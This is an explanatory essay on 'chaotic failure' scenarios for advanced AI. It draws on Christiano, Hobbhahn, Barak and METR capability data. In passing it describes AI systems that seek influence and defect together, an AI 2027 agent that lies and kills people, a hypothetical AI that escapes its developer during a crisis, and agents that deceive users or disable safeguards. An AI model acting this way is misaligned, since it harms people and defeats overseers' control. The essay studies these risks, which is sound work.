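# How fast AI progress, wide deployment and economic dependence could end in a chaotic failure

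## The scenario and what counts as a chaotic failure

A chaotic failure is one of several ways in which the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end badly. Companies deploy systems that mostly work, and other people come to rely on them. Then something breaks, and the damage spreads faster than anyone can respond. Investigators later find a dozen mistakes but no culprit. No one takes a decisive action, unlike in the better-known scenarios, where a single machine outwits its makers and seizes power, or a government or terrorist group uses AI as a weapon. Some people who work on AI safety think that an AI catastrophe, if one comes, would probably take this form, though some of them think that things will more likely go well.

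### The vocabulary

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human input. A system that compares fares, pays with the company's card and files the receipt is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to book a flight is not. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent also adapts to uncertain outcomes and may delegate tasks to other agents. When an agent delegates, it can pass on a mistake as an instruction to another agent before any person has looked at it.

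*Transformative AI* is AI able to do most valuable cognitive work, with economic effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A transformative system need not be superintelligent, since it could do the work of most accountants and programmers and still fall short of the best of them. Many writers also use the looser term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that roughly matches people across all kinds of cognitive tasks.

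*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a weaker kind he calls "bounded misalignment", in which the failure is still related to the task the model was given. The model may do a narrow version of the task that meets the letter of the request, or it may be so eager to finish that it violates limits any user would have taken for granted. Barak contrasts this with scheming, in which a model pretends to work on the task while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. His impression, which he does not claim to have proved, is that today's models show bounded misalignment, and he does not rule out that more capable models will scheme. An AI takeover requires something like scheming, but a chaotic failure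 can happen with only bounded misalignment.

### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote an early and much-cited version of this scenario, *What failure looks like* (2019). He described a failure with a slow part and a sudden part, and said that failure would probably not fit the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

The slow part of the failure concerns measurement. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that can be measured over short periods, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. Persuading a voter is such a goal, unlike helping the voter find out what is true. Christiano expected the gap between progress on these two kinds of goal to widen as AI took over more of the work. Police forces would drive down reported crime and companies would drive up profit, but these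 figures would gradually stop reflecting safety and value. People could fix the measures for a while, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning. People would then lose the ability to steer their society, quite possibly without everyone ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

The sudden part concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own ends would also score well, since good scores are how a system gets into use. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, though he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. In his scenario, they have spread through companies, police forces and armies when a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems meet conditions unlike anything in their training and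 misbehave. This makes conditions stranger still, so more systems fail, and frightened people add mistakes of their own. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Failures are *correlated* when they occur together because the failing systems share something, such as a model, a supplier, an update or a design. The influence-seeking systems in his scenario also share an incentive, because once society can no longer recover, they gain nothing further by behaving well and all have reason to stop at about the same time.

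Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used to hold a version of this view, with scheming playing a larger part and arriving earlier. By January 2025 he had moved to something messier, which he set out in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) while disclaiming any novelty. The outline runs as follows. AI progress keeps accelerating. Companies, governments and armies all see this and understand what is at stake. They make decisions under time pressure and with poor information, and at any moment a great many things could go wrong. Each of them behaves in a way that makes sense given its incentives. Institutions built for slower times cannot coordinate a response, and at least one of the dangers becomes real and does irreversible damage. Hobbhahn lists five, which together make up what he calls a powder keg:

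- a war, because one country has gained a strategic lead in AI or because others fear that it will;
- large-scale misuse by one country or organisation, for example to create a new pandemic;
- a company that grows too powerful for any government to control, and grabs power;
- a country that does the same to other countries;
- an AI that takes control itself.

The scenario rests on two main assumptions. The first is that developers can align transformative AI well enough for it to be enormously useful but do not know how to align superintelligence. The second is that the transition from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, with at least three developers within six months of each other, so any developer that waits risks being overtaken. Under these assumptions, all five dangers grow at once. Hobbhahn also assumes that developers keep releasing systems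 with known faults because the benefits seem to outweigh them. In the timetable he borrowed, AI can replace a top laboratory researcher in 2027, and there are billions of superhuman AIs across every part of society by 2030, but the scenario depends much less on those dates than on how long the transition takes.

The length of the transition is also the part of the scenario most open to challenge. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post in 2019, thought that the intermediate states were unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier harm, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, the transition may be too short for the damage the scenario describes. Christiano had conceded in the post that faster progress would leave less time for broad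 deployment and bring his expectations closer to the stereotype, in which the trouble unfolds inside one laboratory. The scenario therefore needs progress to be too fast for institutions to keep up but slow enough for AI to be widely deployed first. Hobbhahn supports his range mainly by supposing that reaching superintelligence will take more computing power and better training methods, which is reasonable but does not establish a figure.

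Barak described a similar picture in July 2026, writing in a personal capacity. He sorts bad outcomes into overlapping families: catastrophic misuse, catastrophic misalignment, the concentration of power in a few hands, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a remainder he calls "hot mess". In a hot mess, AI turns out very badly for humans, but nobody can point to a single event or cause. Its ingredients are mostly milder versions of the other families. They include safety incidents that frighten people without being catastrophic, inequality that weakens social cohesion without creating a permanent underclass, disinformation, wild swings between reckless deployment and panicky restriction, and nuclear powers that fear losing their edge. He sketches one way these could lead to a first strike between great powers. He guesses that if the transition to AGI goes badly, it will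 go badly in this way.

Barak describes the category as a catch-all, which gives it an advantage in any comparison of likelihood because it includes whatever the narrower categories leave out. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, had made a related argument. He thought AI could go wrong in so many separate ways that no single story was likely to cover most of the probability, and that a vivid story might make readers overlook the rest. A broad category avoids that objection but predicts very little. Barak does give one substantive reason to doubt the main alternative, AI takeover. He observes that models have become very capable without showing the adversarial scheming that takeover stories need, which leaves more of the remaining risk for everything else. Neither he nor Hobbhahn offers a probability or a model. These are the judgements of well-informed people in the same small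 field, and Hobbhahn's grew out of Christiano's post, so their agreement should not count as several independent findings.

Hobbhahn, Barak and Christiano are not predicting catastrophe either. Hobbhahn says that chaos is his median scenario *for catastrophe*, roughly the middle of the range of disasters he can imagine, not his median scenario for the future. He finds it plausible that AI development will go very well. Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

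In the more recent *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Kendiukhov discusses a related kind of failure, caused by plain incompetence, and argues that people who study AI risk pay it too little attention ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). One example is a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so with the sign reversed, the model learned to produce as much of it as it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished. Hobbhahn's scenario doesn't require such blunders and can happen even if everyone involved is competent.

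### Six stages

The sequence below is reconstructed from texts by Christiano, Hobbhahn and Barak, which do not divide events into numbered stages. It uses an imaginary bank as the running example.

1. **Fast capability gains.** Within two years AI agents go from tasks that take a bank clerk an hour to tasks that take a whole department a month, while the rules for banks still assume the older systems.
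2. **Wide deployment despite known faults.** The bank puts an agent in charge of checking payments, knowing that it sometimes invents a record, because competitors already save money by doing the same.
3. **Costly dependence.** Three years later the bank has let go the staff who could check payments by hand, and withdrawing the agent would cost far more than adopting it did.
4. **A shock that spreads.** A faulty update reaches the model that several hundred banks share, and payments freeze at all of them within the hour.
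5. **A failed response.** Regulators cannot tell a fault from an attack, each government suspects a rival, and the banks and the model's supplier wait for each other to act.
6. **Lasting damage.** By the time payments flow again thousands of firms have closed for good, and a government that took emergency powers for a month never gives them back.

The first, second and fifth stages come mostly from Hobbhahn. The third and fourth come from Christiano, who found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a cascade of failures unless they had already made a large and expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. Both accounts end in irreversible damage. Barak adds more to the list of contributing factors than to the order of events, and most of those factors would make the fifth stage worse.

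The stages can occur in a different order. A shock can come before anyone depends on the technology, for instance, but then it probably remains a nuisance, because the bank can switch the agent off and the clerks can take over. In this sense, each stage needs the earlier ones. To take an invented figure, if each of the six stages had an 80 per cent chance of occurring once the earlier ones had occurred, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Halving the chance of any one stage would halve the total.

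The powder keg has the opposite structure. If each of the five dangers has an independent 10 per cent chance of exploding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Removing one danger entirely lowers that only to 34 per cent. This helps explain why Hobbhahn finds his own scenario unsatisfying and cannot say which danger people should work on. But the dangers share a background of rapid progress, hasty deployment and institutions that cannot cope. If the sequence of stages is roughly right, work on that background reduces several dangers at once, so the situation is somewhat less hopeless than a list of separate dangers suggests.

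### The definition

A chaotic failure is a severe, widespread breakdown caused by several interacting failures, with no single decisive cause and no actor in control of the outcome. It may be temporary or permanent.

A *breakdown* means that things people need stop working, such as payments, electricity, food supplies and public order. "Severe" and "widespread" have no sharp threshold, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases. Failures *interact* when one makes another more likely or more harmful, so ten unrelated computer outages in the same week would not count.

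A chaotic failure has no single decisive cause. Here, a cause is decisive if it would have done damage on about the same scale even if everything else had worked as it should. A large asteroid is decisive in this sense. A faulty update is not, because with clerks at their desks and a regulator who understood the problem, the banks would have had only an afternoon of disruption. It isn't enough that the disaster would not have happened without the cause. That may be true of every mishap in a long chain, including the update and the bank's decision to let its clerks go, and if it made a cause decisive, no failure would be chaotic. A chaotic failure can therefore be preventable at many points even though no single cause is decisive.

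*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify what "no actor in control" means. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. An actor in control must be able to choose and revise its goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subordinates or subsystems whose goals fit well enough with its own. Formal authority is not one of these requirements. A finance minister with every legal power over the banks is not in control of a payments crisis if her reports are six hours old and the crisis changes every ten minutes. Christiano gives a starker example, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

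Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Enough disruption can cause this, even with AI far below superintelligence. They also note that control is relative to an actor and a level. For example, a bank may have full control of its own books while the country has lost control of its payments. In the definition, control of the *outcome* means control at the level where the breakdown as a whole gets better or worse.

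The last clause departs from Hobbhahn, whose scenario by construction ends in irreversible catastrophe. Here a breakdown counts as a chaotic failure even if society recovers. Whether harms accumulate until recovery is impossible is a separate question. The definition is narrower than his in another respect, because it excludes outcomes that leave somebody firmly in charge, even if the events leading to them are chaotic. Some of his five dangers end this way, for example with a company or an AI that has grabbed power.

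### Takeovers, slow decline and ordinary crises

*A planned AI takeover* has an actor in control. The standard example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that aimed for predictive accuracy but presented the story as one of many possible futures. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds a series of increasingly capable agents. One of them develops long-term goals that conflict with its makers' and starts aligning its successor to itself instead of to them. The company finds evidence that the AI has been lying, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues, and the AI uses the rivalry with China to get itself into the government and the armed forces. When there are enough robots that it no longer needs people, it kills them with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown"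 ending, outside experts help build an AI that follows instructions, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up directing it. Much goes wrong in the story, but neither ending is a chaotic failure, because in each one somebody sets a goal and reliably reaches it, the AI in the first and the committee in the second.

The group's thinking has since moved a little towards the messier picture. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* draws on the state of the industry at the start of 2026 and has two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, an even smaller gap than the six months in Hobbhahn's scenario. But a scenario with more capable planners is chaotic only if none of them, alone or in a coalition, can still reliably achieve its goals.

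Gradual disempowerment differs from a chaotic failure in that it involves no breakdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well in large part because they need people. Consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending in the American economy and workers receive around 60 per cent of its income, so firms have to please people as customers and attract them as staff. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. Once AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes every firm and ministry to use fewer people, and those that hold out lose ground. Votes, purchases and strikes then have less influence, and institutions drift towards whatever their remaining incentives reward. Drift in one institution adds to drift in others. Companies grown rich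 on automation can buy political influence, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power or any group coordinating it.

Gradual disempowerment, like a chaotic failure, has nobody in control of the outcome, but there is no moment when things visibly stop working. On the milder of the paths that Kulveit and colleagues consider, output grows, crime falls and public services improve while people's influence shrinks. The two could easily combine, since a population that has handed over most of its skilled work to AI will be badly placed when a shock arrives. Christiano's post already describes a slow loss of influence followed by a sudden failure. Still, the two call for different evidence. Someone worried about disempowerment would look at workers' share of income, while someone worried about chaotic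 failure would look at how many banks share one model and whether any of them can run without it.

*An ordinary crisis* may involve AI throughout and do a lot of harm. Suppose a bad update to a scheduling agent grounds several airlines for two days. Engineers find the fault and withdraw the update, and flights resume. This crisis is ordinary because it had one decisive cause and somebody controlled the repair. Most crises remain ordinary because some safeguard holds when another fails, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that layered safeguards work mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against systemic risks. One reason is that the layers have to be independent. If an airline's backup scheduler runs on the same model as the main one, the same fault can disable both.

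A chaotic failure therefore differs from an ordinary crisis in degree, and a crisis can become a chaotic failure while it is going on. Christiano instead sees the key difference between his sudden failure and a normal accident as the powerful influence-seeking systems that remain afterwards, which people probably cannot get rid of. The definition used here does not require such systems. A breakdown among systems that do not seek influence would also qualify if it were bad enough and nobody could stop it.

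### Two hard cases

The definition doesn't mention AI, so we can ask whether it also covers historical events such as the outbreak of the First World War. Hobbhahn describes the mood of his scenario as Cold War tension combined with the messiness of the First World War's beginning. Barak says that no party intended a four-year global conflict, and that it arose from structural factors and one immediate trigger.

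The First World War was severe and widespread, and the failures interacted, as each power's mobilisation gave its neighbours a reason to mobilise. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 was a trigger but not a decisive cause. Europe had come through several dangerous crises in the preceding six years without a general war, and with calmer governments it could have come through this one. But the war may not meet the last condition, because in one sense somebody may have had a goal and achieved it. Historians have argued for a century about how far leaders in Berlin and Vienna wanted a war, or at least knowingly accepted one.

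Whether 1914 counts as a chaotic failure depends on which outcome we mean. If we mean the outbreak of war, the answer depends on which historians are right, and 1914 is a doubtful example on the harsher reading of German and Austrian policy. If we mean the war that followed, with four years of slaughter and the collapse of both empires, nobody was in control of it on any reading, and those who may have wanted a war wanted a very different one. This applies fairly directly to AI, because a company or government may well choose an early step in a chaotic failure deliberately without controlling where it leads. But the comparison doesn't show that an AI crisis is likely to go the same way, since other crises before 1914 died down.

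The other hard case is a breakdown that a misaligned AI exploits but did not cause. In the example of the bank and its frozen payments, suppose that another AI, unconnected to the faulty update, has goals of its own and has been waiting for an opportunity. In the confusion it copies itself out of its developer's computers and offers its services to desperate ministries. They accept, and a year later no government can act against it. Is this a chaotic failure or a takeover?

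The scenario is a chaotic failure at first and a takeover later. The breakdown fits the definition of a chaotic failure because it had several interacting causes, and the AI did not produce it and could not have. The scenario becomes a takeover when the AI can reliably get what it wants, because an actor is then in control. Christiano and Shulman had essentially this argument in 2019, and each was right about a different part of the story. Shulman complained that Christiano's phrasing left readers unaware that the story ends with AI systems in command of overwhelming military force. Christiano granted that he had understated the end state, but defended his focus on the earlier period because that was the last time anyone could have done something about it.

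Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the AI did not start the freeze but deliberately prolonged it. If it could count on the result, it was in control, and this is a takeover that began with a lucky accident. If it was gambling, and its meddling made everything worse without getting it what it wanted, the breakdown is still chaotic and the AI's conduct is one more failure among the others. The breakdown is also chaotic if many AI systems each grab what they can when order collapses, at least until one of them comes out on top. During an actual crisis, nobody may be able to tell these cases apart, because an AI that had caused the shock would have every reason to look like a bystander.

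## Capability gains that outpace adaptation

The sequence starts with fast capability gains, which can do harm only if banks, regulators and security teams adjust more slowly than AI improves. An institution that takes thirty years to respond can be too slow even for a technology that takes twenty years to mature.

### Measuring progress in hours

The most widely used measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

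METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models appear. It has collected over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. For most tasks it pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

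P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long agents take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

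Horizons have grown quickly. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because an agent that passes nearly every task fails too rarely to show where its success rate drops to half. METR responded with a harder set of tasks, some of them far longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used these tasks for an update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

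That is about twice as fast as METR's original figure. The 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up since 2024. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR put the possible faster rate at a doubling every four months. The slower figure averages over more years, while the faster one better reflects current training methods but could be a temporary burst. The overall trend changed little when METR revised its tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

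### What a two-year delay costs

The difference between a doubling time of four months and one of seven matters more the longer institutions take to adjust. If an institution takes T months to adjust and task length doubles every D months, task length will grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) in that time.

| Time needed to adjust | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
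| 1 month (a security team fixing a flaw) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 months (a firm testing a new system) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 years (a regulator writing a rule) | 11 | 64 | about 100 |

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator takes two years to bring in rules for AI agents in banks, and starts when the agents can do work that takes a clerk an hour. If the length of the tasks they can do doubles every seven months, they will be able to do about 11 hours' work by the time the rules take effect. If it doubles every four months, they will be able to do 64 hours' work, or about eight working days. The bank will then be using something closer to a temporary member of staff than to the letter-drafting tool the regulator wrote the rules for.

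The table also shows that the premise is much stronger for some institutions than for others. The doubling time makes little difference to a team that responds within a month. Some rules also remain useful as agents become more capable, such as a requirement that a person approve every payment above a certain sum, provided the person can still judge what the agent has done. Institutions can also use AI to adjust faster, though that will shorten a technical analysis more than a public consultation.

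### A second measure

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. The overall score hides some unevenness, since Astra scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

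The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the index's growth as 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of the fastest forecasts, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months on Epoch's figure and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's. These results agree with the faster of METR's estimates, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

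Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which every extra point means the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius means the same amount of heat. Without such a scale, we cannot say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Task length in hours looks like a suitable measure, but going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller step in ability than going from eight to sixteen. This is a serious objection to extrapolating a curve to superintelligence, but it matters less to a regulator, who mainly needs to know which jobs an agent can do now that it could not do when drafting of the rules began.

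### What long tasks leave out

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR said it was unclear how its results corresponded to real-world impact. The professionals it hires start each task with as little context as a new employee, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do what someone who knows the company does in eight hours. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents do worse on messier tasks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

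Reliability is another gap. With β = 1 in the formula above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, so the ten-minute figure is an extrapolation and could be quite wrong. It still suggests why an agent can be very useful to a programmer who checks every result, but unsafe for a bank to use for payments without supervision.

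METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best, and benchmarks are easiest to build, where a computer can check the answer at once, so the best-known charts may show AI at its strongest.

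Data from inside the AI companies supports the same conclusion. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his figures, estimates that convert capability scores into METR horizons are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

A 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-world time horizons leaves less time to adapt than it seems to. It amounts to about five doublings, so if the ratio stays constant, real-world horizons will reach the current benchmark level in 20 months if they double every four months, or in about three years if they double every seven. Naam concedes that exponential growth makes up such gaps. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts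 implied.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which means that the length of task they could complete at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Part of the change may come from staff giving the agents different work. These gains are compatible with slow progress in reliability if agents are getting much better at occasionally finishing long tasks but only slowly better at finishing short ones every time. That combination would raise the risk of a chaotic failure, because it would tempt firms to hand over larger jobs while the rate of small mistakes fell slowly.

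Firms can also adopt AI slowly, which delays both its benefits and the dependence on it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

So far the doubling time has been fixed, but it could shrink if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Agents that write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs help researchers finish the next model sooner, and that model is better at the same work.

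Such a loop can settle or run away, depending on its *feedback gain*, the share of a change that returns as a further change after one round. Suppose better tools raise the pace of research by 10 per cent, and the improved models that result raise it by another 5, then 2.5, and so on. The gain is 0.5, and the pace settles 20 per cent above where it began. With a gain of 1 or more, the additions never shrink, and research keeps accelerating until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, holds it back. The term "recursive self-improvement" often refers to this self-sustaining kind of loop, or to AI that designs its successor with no human help.

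METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration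 to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers, putting their own productivity with the best internal model at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but even if the twelvefold gain were accurate, the overall gain could be modest. If half the work of producing a model went 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, did not speed up, the total time would fall to 54 per cent of what it was, making progress 1.85 times as fast.

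It is hard to judge how reliable the estimated doubling is, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, and that only the unreleased models make this hard to believe. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. AI is probably speeding up progress, but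 the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

The feedback loop exists, but nobody has shown that it sustains itself. None of these figures measures its gain, and a doubling is compatible with a gain well below 1. People still do the most important parts of the work. OpenAI's staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind the Astra models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident in that finding.

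The research loop is also an example of slow adaptation. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after that date. At the faster rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete roughly doubles in that time.

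### How soon, and for how long

METR's report led several prominent forecasters to shorten their timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes dates this near as outliers even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of years. It also notes that their community is small. A few shared assumptions could explain much of their agreement.

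Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is somewhat less certain than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though not far under, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the predicted dates by years, so careful people can disagree about the same chart. Naam thinks the charts behind the early dates are wrong because they leave out the messiness of real work. The dispute is largely about whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to choosing research directions and running projects, and METR's November results suggest that it has only partly done so.

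The chaotic scenario needs time for wide deployment, so earlier superintelligence would not necessarily make it more likely. Hobbhahn's range for the gap between transformative AI and superintelligence is six months to three years. A regulator who began a two-year process when transformative AI arrived would finish a year before superintelligence if the gap were three years, and eighteen months after it if the gap were six months. However, the bank in the running example took three years to become dependent on its agent, and superintelligence in 2027 would leave little time for such dependence to develop, so the most alarming forecasts are not the best evidence for this scenario.

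### Whether mediocre AI would be enough

In the story "Slopworld 2035", the pseudonymous writer titotal imagines a catastrophe caused by AI that is less intelligent than the people it replaces. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99 per cent of the architects and sells designs through a chatbot. One developer's apartment block has permanent mould and a basement in the wrong place for the pipes, but the design was so cheap that he still makes a profit. Vastum loses money, but its investors cover the losses in the hope that the AI will improve. Other industries also replace their experts with AI. Each round of firings leaves fewer people who can correct the AI's mistakes, and planes crash and blackouts spread. Eventually an official connects the nuclear arsenal to an AI warning system that performed well in over a million hours of simulations, and the system mistakes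 balloons for missiles.

titotal does not expect this to happen. The story needs AI somewhat better than existed at the time of writing, a public far more willing to accept it, and a class of wealthy owners strong enough to resist the backlash that titotal would otherwise expect. But titotal considers it more likely than the usual stories of AI takeover, since it requires much less capable AI and would work even if the AI were perfectly well-meaning.

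If that is right, the sequence can occur without fast progress, as long as people trust AI with more than it can do. Fast progress can lead to this misplaced trust because a firm learns little about this year's agent from its tests of last year's. Hype and cost-cutting can also lead to it, whether progress is fast or slow. Slow progress does have the large advantage of giving customers and voters time to notice problems and object.

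The illustrative arithmetic for the six stages therefore needs correcting, because it treated every stage as necessary, so halving the chance of fast progress halved the chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the chance of firms deploying faulty AI widely is 80 per cent if progress is fast and 40 per cent if it is slow. If the chance of fast progress is 80 per cent, the overall chance of wide deployment is 72 per cent. Halving the chance of fast progress to 40 per cent lowers the chance of wide deployment only to 56 per cent, because many firms would still replace their staff with an agent they knew was unreliable if it was cheap enough.

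## Why AI systems are deployed despite known faults

Developers release AI systems despite already knowing about many of their faults. Hobbhahn attributes this to a series of decisions that each look sensible at the time.

### How each release comes to look reasonable

The argument assumes that developers partly succeed. They train models on ratings from people and other AI systems until the models behave roughly as intended and do a great deal of useful work. But the developers do not find a way to make a model's goals reliable in unfamiliar situations. The models still invent facts, though less often than before, and sometimes pursue a slightly different goal from the one the developers had in mind.

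In Hobbhahn's scenario, developers therefore monitor what agents do and what they write while reasoning, and block actions that look wrong. These safeguards catch many mistakes, but some of the ones they miss cost money and others kill people. The developers compare these accidents to those of self-driving cars, which are bound to cause some harm but do more good overall. Hobbhahn thinks they are right about the early systems, but the critics in his scenario worry about the more capable successors.

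People gradually get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. Agents regularly try to deceive their users or switch off safeguards that slow them down, but they either don't try to gain much power or get caught. Developers say they still use these systems because they are also very good at coding. No single failure is bad enough to justify stopping, so developers keep releasing new systems.

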